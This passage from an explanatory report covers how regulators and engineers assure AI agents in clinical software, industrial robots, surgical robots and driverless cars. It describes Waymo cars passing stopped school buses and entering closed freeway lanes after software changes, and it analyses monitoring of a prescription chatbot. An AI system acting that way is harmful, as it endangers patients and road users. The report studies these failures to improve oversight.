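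The trade moves some of the risk to patients, and how much harm it does depends on how fast monitoring detects a problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations a week, 1% of them unsafe, and clinicians review a random sample of 200. They would find two unsafe ones in an average week. If they raise an alarm when they find six or more, they will raise a false alarm less than once a year on average.

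If an update raises the unsafe share to 3%, the clinicians have a 56% chance each week of finding at least six unsafe recommendations, so they take an average of 1.8 weeks to raise the alarm. By then the agent has made about 360 more unsafe recommendations than it would have without the update. This assumes that the clinicians recognise every unsafe recommendation in their sample.

Rare, serious errors are much harder to catch this way. If 1 recommendation in 10,000 contained a fatal error, there would be about one such error a week, but the sample would include one only about every 50 weeks. Staff might notice a death sooner, but they would have to connect it with the agent. So the trade is easier to defend for errors that are frequent, mild and reversible than for errors in recommending a thrombolytic. The FDA could limit the trade to devices that rank low on the consequences axis.

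The FDA may not make the trade or be able to enforce it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after launch to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. The agency may also need new powers to enforce the monitoring. Some manufacturers oppose the monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that industry groups argued against universal monitoring requirements in a consultation on the real-world performance of AI devices.

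The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. These agents could review every output instead of 2%, but they would need their own evaluation. A supervising agent built on the same language model as the device might miss the same errors.

### When a supplier changes the model

Many medical products rely on a language model from another company. The supplier may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the product's developer may not know what changed. The FDA told its advisers in 2024 that these models "will change over time".

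The FDA is considering several levels of control. For a small change, a developer might only have to keep internal records, while a larger one might need the agency's permission first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but only if the developer can describe them in advance, which is difficult when another company decides what to change.

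Developers can reduce the problem by negotiating a contractual right to stay on a fixed version and to be told about updates in advance, as Innolitics recommends. If the supplier later withdraws that version, though, the problem is only postponed. Innolitics has also proposed running a set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes.

After an update, the developer can repeat the original benchmarks and compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 45. The totals alone leave some doubt about whether the new version is worse (*p* ≈ 0.08). But suppose the new version fails 25 cases that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed. If neither version were better, each of these 35 cases would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

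$$p = 2\sum_{k=25}^{35}\binom{35}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{35} \approx 0.017$$

This is much stronger evidence that the update made the device worse. Clinicians should also read the 25 new failures, because one tenfold overdose could matter more than ten corrected spelling mistakes.

Developers who replace a planner's language model need to test the new model together with the rest of the system. In a system like R-LLMC, one model proposes treatments and a separate critic scores them. A new model may propose treatments unlike those the critic learned from, so the critic's scores can become less reliable even if the critic itself hasn't changed.

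The FDA has also suggested that a supplier could file confidential information about its model with the agency, such as its design, training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device developers could then refer to the file with the supplier's permission. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the maker of a drug's gel capsule, which may tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

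Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose such information. A file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so the device's developer would still have to show that the finished product is safe.

### Changes that leave the model alone

An agent's behaviour can change while its model and version number stay the same. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that members at a meeting of the FDA's advisers on generative AI recommended that the agency examine how a model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, affects its responses. The reasoning budget, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers, deserves the same attention. A supplier might reduce it to save money, and the agent might then choose a treatment before considering a better one.

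Heavier load can have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital's agent makes 500 decisions a day and passes late ones to a doctor. This fallback was safe in the original tests only because the agent rarely used it. In those tests, 1% of decisions were late, which would mean five a day at the hospital. If more wards use the same server and 20% are late, the doctor gets 100. At seven minutes each, the extra work grows from 35 minutes a day to nearly 12 hours.

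A developer could treat each of these changes as a reason to repeat part of the evidence:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reasoning budget | The planner stops before it finds a good action | Quality and safety of its choices at the new budget |
| Larger reasoning budget or more candidates | Answers arrive late, or the search exploits errors in the score | Latency, and true outcomes on the selected plans |
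| Heavier server load | More decisions go to the fallback | Latency at peak load, and whether staff can cope |
| New critic or reward | The planner prefers different treatments | The score's accuracy on the plans it selects |

To notice such changes, the developer needs records of how long each decision took, how many tokens and candidates the planner used, and whether the fallback took over. An alarm could sound whenever these figures leave the range covered by the original tests. This would require few resources and could warn the developer before any patient is harmed.

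### Replies to the FDA

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, supports the two axes but objects to the word "competency", which it argues implies a general, human-like ability. It says developers should instead show how well a device performs particular tasks under the conditions of its intended use. Those tasks might include gathering information, choosing treatment options and responding to new facts.

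The results for Google's g-AMIE support this objection. Its diagnoses were much better than its plans, so a high score for diagnosis would have been poor evidence that it could plan. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the FDA also wants to choose tests according to each device's use.

The Chamber also wants objective rules for placing a device on the grid. Without them, two companies might classify similar products differently, or a company might design a product to stay just below a boundary. The Chamber opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, and contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The FDA is concerned that patients may be unable to recognise a wrong output. Under both positions, the practical test is whether anyone qualified will see an error before it causes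 harm.

Clinicians have focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to answer for the safety and performance of their devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, called for oversight based on risk. Doctors can't inspect a supplier's model or its reward, which supports the providers' view. But a hospital may control the server load and how many staff are available to review decisions, so a developer can't guarantee safety alone.

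MedTech Dive found that patients who took part in the earlier consultation on real-world performance asked for stronger reporting after launch. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies preferred the existing rules.

Regulatory and legal specialists have raised more basic problems. Lenz, a medical device regulation expert, notes that developers normally derive a product's pass marks from its design requirements, and that the FDA hasn't explained how to write such requirements for software with open-ended outputs. A planner's requirements could include the longest acceptable response time and the highest acceptable rate of unsafe doses. Some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

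### Rules in the EU and UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already sets binding rules for medical software. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a decision could cause serious harm, and class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

These classes depend mainly on the consequences of an error, whereas the FDA's grid also considers how independently the software acts. The EU does have a special rule for closed-loop devices, which both measure a patient's condition and treat it. The rule puts them in class III, while the FDA put Control-IQ's dosing software in class II.

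The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need independent assessment, including risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. A developer can also describe future changes at the first assessment, much as in a US change control plan. These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

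Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which grew out of older EU law, have placed much medical software in class I, the lowest class. Manufacturers generally assess class I products themselves. Since 16 June 2025, they have also had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices in use, including a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. For some software, Britain therefore already combines light checks before sale with closer monitoring afterwards.

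### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's pilot with Doctronic gives the company's prescription chatbot more authority in three stages. Doctors first review renewals before they take effect, then review 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. In the third stage, the company expects to automate renewals. On the FDA's grid, the chatbot would move from supervised to autonomous action.

The second stage is already a large step, because a patient may have taken the wrong drug by the time a doctor reads the case. Utah could set a pass mark for it. If doctors found four or fewer dangerous renewals among 1,000 patients, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But 1,000 patients spread over the pilot's 192 drugs is only about five per drug, so the state would learn little about any one of them. A cautious state could release drugs from review in groups, starting with those where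 a mistaken renewal does the least harm.

The early results have gaps. The doctors who agreed with 91% of the chatbot's recommended renewals worked for Doctronic, whereas the FDA's proposals call for independent judges. The 91% figure also excludes cases in which the chatbot did not recommend renewal. Some of those patients may have needed their medicine, and a delay could harm them too.

Before the last stage, Utah could ask doctors from outside the company to review a random sample of renewals and refusals. It could then publish how many of the errors they found were dangerous.

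## Safety standards for robots and driverless vehicles

Medical regulators are still working out how to test an agent that chooses treatments. Engineers who build industrial machines have mostly avoided the equivalent problem by adding separate safety functions, such as speed limits and emergency stops, whose reliability they can calculate. They choose these functions by identifying how the machine could hurt someone, and they rarely try to prove that the software choosing a robot's next task is safe.

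### How engineers rate a safety function

The process starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers remove hazards by design where they can, for example by rounding a sharp edge or using a weaker motor. For each remaining hazard, they specify a safety function. They decide how reliable it must be based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

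ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades reliability in performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both scales are based on the hourly rate of dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to protect anyone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Continuous running per failure, at the band's upper limit |
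|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,142 years |

Suppose a robot arm has to stop when someone walks up to it. The arm could break a bone and people approach it many times a day, but they can usually step back in time. Under these conditions, ISO 13849 requires performance level d (PL d). If the scanner that detects people has 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for PL d. The engineers also have to check the design's structure, for example whether a single fault could disable the stop function.

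The function itself can be very simple. It has to stop the arm before a person reaches it, so it triggers when the person is closer than

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s$$

where *v<sub>h</sub>* is the person's speed, *v<sub>r</sub>* is the robot's speed, *t<sub>r</sub>* is the time the system takes to react, *t<sub>s</sub>* is the time the arm takes to stop and *d<sub>s</sub>* is how far it moves while stopping. For a person who walks at 1.6 m/s and an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, the distance is 0.89 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors. Nothing in the formula depends on why the arm was moving.

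### Why a learned planner is hard to rate

Scanners and brakes fail when parts wear out or break at random, and manufacturers can measure how often that happens. Software doesn't wear out, but a planner that misreads a certain corridor sign may do so every time. Its failure rate therefore depends on where the sign hangs, so the same planner could fail ten times a day in one hospital and never in another.

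For ordinary safety software, the standards rely mainly on engineers specifying exactly what each function must do, reviewing the code against that specification and testing it. A large learned planner has no complete specification, and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that a reviewer can't check the way they would check code.

Testing alone would take too long. To support a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a developer would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, which would take fifty robots running day and night nearly seven years. Developers therefore usually leave the planner unrated and let the rated functions overrule it, as in the runtime checks described earlier.

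### The 2025 standard for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, follows this approach. Its previous edition required PL d and a redundant design for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the 2025 edition largely drops that rule and assigns a level to each safety function. The automation company KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour as one alternative to the old requirement. The arm in the example above would meet that limit.

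ANSI, the US standards institute, lists other changes, including two classes of robot, a maximum-force test for Class I robots, and cybersecurity requirements. Cybersecurity matters for a planner that receives instructions over a network because an intruder who can change a speed limit can defeat even a reliable stop function.

How the standard affects a planner therefore depends mainly on what the planner is allowed to do. A language model could choose which part the arm picks up next without meeting a performance level, as long as rated safety functions limit the arm's speed, force and position. A learned vision system that decides when the arm must stop for a person is part of a safety function and has to meet the performance level for that function.

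The 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics* became a harmonised standard in the EU on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the standard excludes medical and healthcare robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public, so it wouldn't cover a delivery robot in a hospital corridor.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

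In December 2026 the EU still applied its 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Unlike the directive, the regulation deals explicitly with machines that learn.

The EU Machinery Regulation's list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). An independent body, not just the manufacturer, must assess these components. The certification company Nemko takes the category to cover any AI system that performs a safety function. The wording is narrower, and it could be disputed whether it covers a model that was trained on data but stopped learning before sale. A planner that only picks tasks may fall outside the category if other components keep people safe.

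Other duties apply to the whole machine. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that manufacturers of self-evolving machines must log safety-relevant decisions and keep human intervention possible. The regulation also requires control systems to keep these machines within a defined task and movement space. Robot engineers know how to enforce a movement space with rated position limits. Enforcing a defined task is harder, because the machine may have to recognise what it is holding or where it is.

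A vision system that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 brings the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules to reduce the overlap. Standards for AI in machinery don't exist yet. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers can meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act, and they must assess risks against current technical knowledge even where no harmonised standard is available.

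### Robots that can fall over

An emergency stop makes most robot arms safe, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. BSI, the British standards body, found that existing standards don't fully cover this risk. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively.

The standard meant to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a draft, which ISO lists at the committee stage. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of moving. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to justify its own fallback. For example, a two-legged robot might crouch before it cuts the power,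 but its balance software would then be part of the safety function because it has to keep working during an emergency.

### The safety case for a driverless car

A driverless car on a public road can't rely on a simple stop function, because stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash. The developer therefore also has to justify the planner's decisions.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, sets out how to make a safety case for products that work without a human driver. It lists topics that the case must address, such as unusual road users, sensor faults, maintenance and software updates, but doesn't prescribe a design, a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. The developer must also name measurements that would show whether the argument still holds on the road, and an independent assessor must review the case.

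Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published an outline of its safety case in 2023. The top claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that claim, Waymo divides hazards into those from the car's hardware and software architecture, those from its behavior in traffic, and those from running the service, such as how staff respond after a crash. The company sets criteria for each new software version and, before release, decides whether the evidence meets them. On its website, Waymo describes crash data as a check, after release, on whether the approval process worked.

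### What the mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
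| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison includes every crash of the given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

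Other limits matter more for assurance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a careful driver. The traffic data can't be adjusted for time of day. Deaths are also too rare to compare precisely, because at the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over this distance. The human rates cover surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo later had serious trouble.

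An independent analysis supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles. IIHS had to judge which of Waymo's minor crashes a person would have reported. It couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

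### The school-bus recall

Driverless cars with a good crash record can still make planning errors. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, explains the cause:

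1. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had worked for some time without causing the problem.
2. A software version released in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
4. The planner gave more weight to clearing the way than to staying put, so the car passed the bus.

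The planner was pursuing a sensible goal in the wrong situation. A change to a different component exposed the fault, so a test of that component's accuracy could have shown an improvement while the car's decisions got worse. The sensors and collision-avoidance software worked throughout. The cars received 12 traffic citations, but none of these incidents caused a crash, so the crash rates above couldn't include them.

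Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and all 3,067 affected cars had been updated by 17 November. The fix may not have been enough, however. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026 because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the update. A safety case would need evidence that the cars now behave as intended, such as the share of stopped buses they wait for, rather than a record that the new software was installed.

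### Who accepts the evidence

No US federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. States control access to their roads. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate driverless cars, and a second agency regulates paid rides.

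The state can withdraw part of its acceptance by changing the permit. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 to bar its cars from freeways. The cars could still drive on other roads. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction stays until Waymo has corrected the problems.

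Germany requires more before a vehicle can drive on public roads. Under a 2021 law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must grant the vehicle an operating permit, and the responsible state authority must approve the area where it will drive. The operator also needs a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. Approval by area suits a planner because evidence from one city may not apply to another. It also slows expansion, which could lead to more injuries overall if the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers.

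### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots don't plan. A widely used 2017 scale of autonomy runs from level 0, where the surgeon controls every movement, to level 5, where no human is needed. At level 1 the robot steadies or guides the surgeon's hand, and at level 2 it carries out a task the surgeon has set. At level 3 it proposes a plan for the surgeon to approve, and at level 4 it makes decisions under a surgeon's supervision. A 2024 review by Lee and colleagues, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found that 86% of 49 systems were at level 1 and only three reached level 3.

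*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which a robot did part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The robot clipped shut and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, which has to be done before the gallbladder can be taken out. It had learned this from about 17 hours of demonstrations.

SRT-H uses two learned models. The first generates a short written instruction from the camera images, for example to place the next clip or to move the left arm back after a poor grasp. The second turns the instruction and the images into movements. A person can therefore read the robot's next step and replace the instruction in plain language.

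The researchers tested the system on eight gallbladders that it hadn't seen in training. Each procedure had 17 tasks, including placing six clips and making two cuts, and took a little over five minutes. The robot completed all eight procedures without a person guiding its movements, and it corrected its own mistakes. For this part of the operation, it resembled a level 4 system.

Eight successes are a small sample, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 to 5 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and showing a rate below 4 in 1,000 would take about 750 operations without such an injury.

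The conditions were also much easier than in a patient. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot didn't do the difficult work of exposing the duct and artery, which inflammation and scarring can make hard to tell apart. A missed grasp that the robot corrects on a dead organ could tear a blood vessel in a living one. Before a human trial, developers would need results from live animals and from shadow operation during real surgery, and evidence that a surgeon can take over before an error becomes permanent.

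### Is a separate safety layer enough?

There is a good argument that the planner doesn't need its own assurance if safety-rated functions limit the machine's speed, force and position whatever the planner decides. Those limits may be all that safety requires in a fenced factory cell, where the company loses some money if the arm picks up the wrong part.

Elsewhere, a gentle, collision-free action can still cause harm. The corridor robot described earlier never hit anyone while it was moving, but it made wrong decisions about signs and deliveries. If it takes blood to the wrong ward, a force limit won't help the patient who needs it. Similarly, a surgical robot may use the right force but clip the main bile duct instead of the gallbladder's own duct.

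Waymo's freeway problems show that trying to avoid collisions can contribute to driving errors. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars failing to recognise the construction zone or wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. In June, Waymo changed how its cars recognise construction zones and how they prioritise hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused collisions or injuries. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars and is keeping them off freeways while it works on a better fix.

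That restriction is also a safety layer, but it limits the task rather than the movement. Developers can add other layers, and how well they work depends on how easily a machine can identify what it needs to check. A hospital pharmacy can put a barcode on every drawer and keep each drawer locked until its code matches the prescription. This check is simple enough to test thoroughly. A map of planned roadworks can keep a car out of a closed lane, but if the closure is too recent to be on the map, the car depends on learned vision to recognise the cones.

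Tissue has no barcode to scan, and a learned model that labels the duct could make the same mistake as the planner. The most practical check is probably for the robot to wait before each clip or cut until a surgeon has identified the structure. An operation with six clips and two cuts would need eight approvals, far fewer than on a busy sepsis ward. The developer would still have to measure how often surgeons notice that the robot is about to clip or cut the wrong structure.
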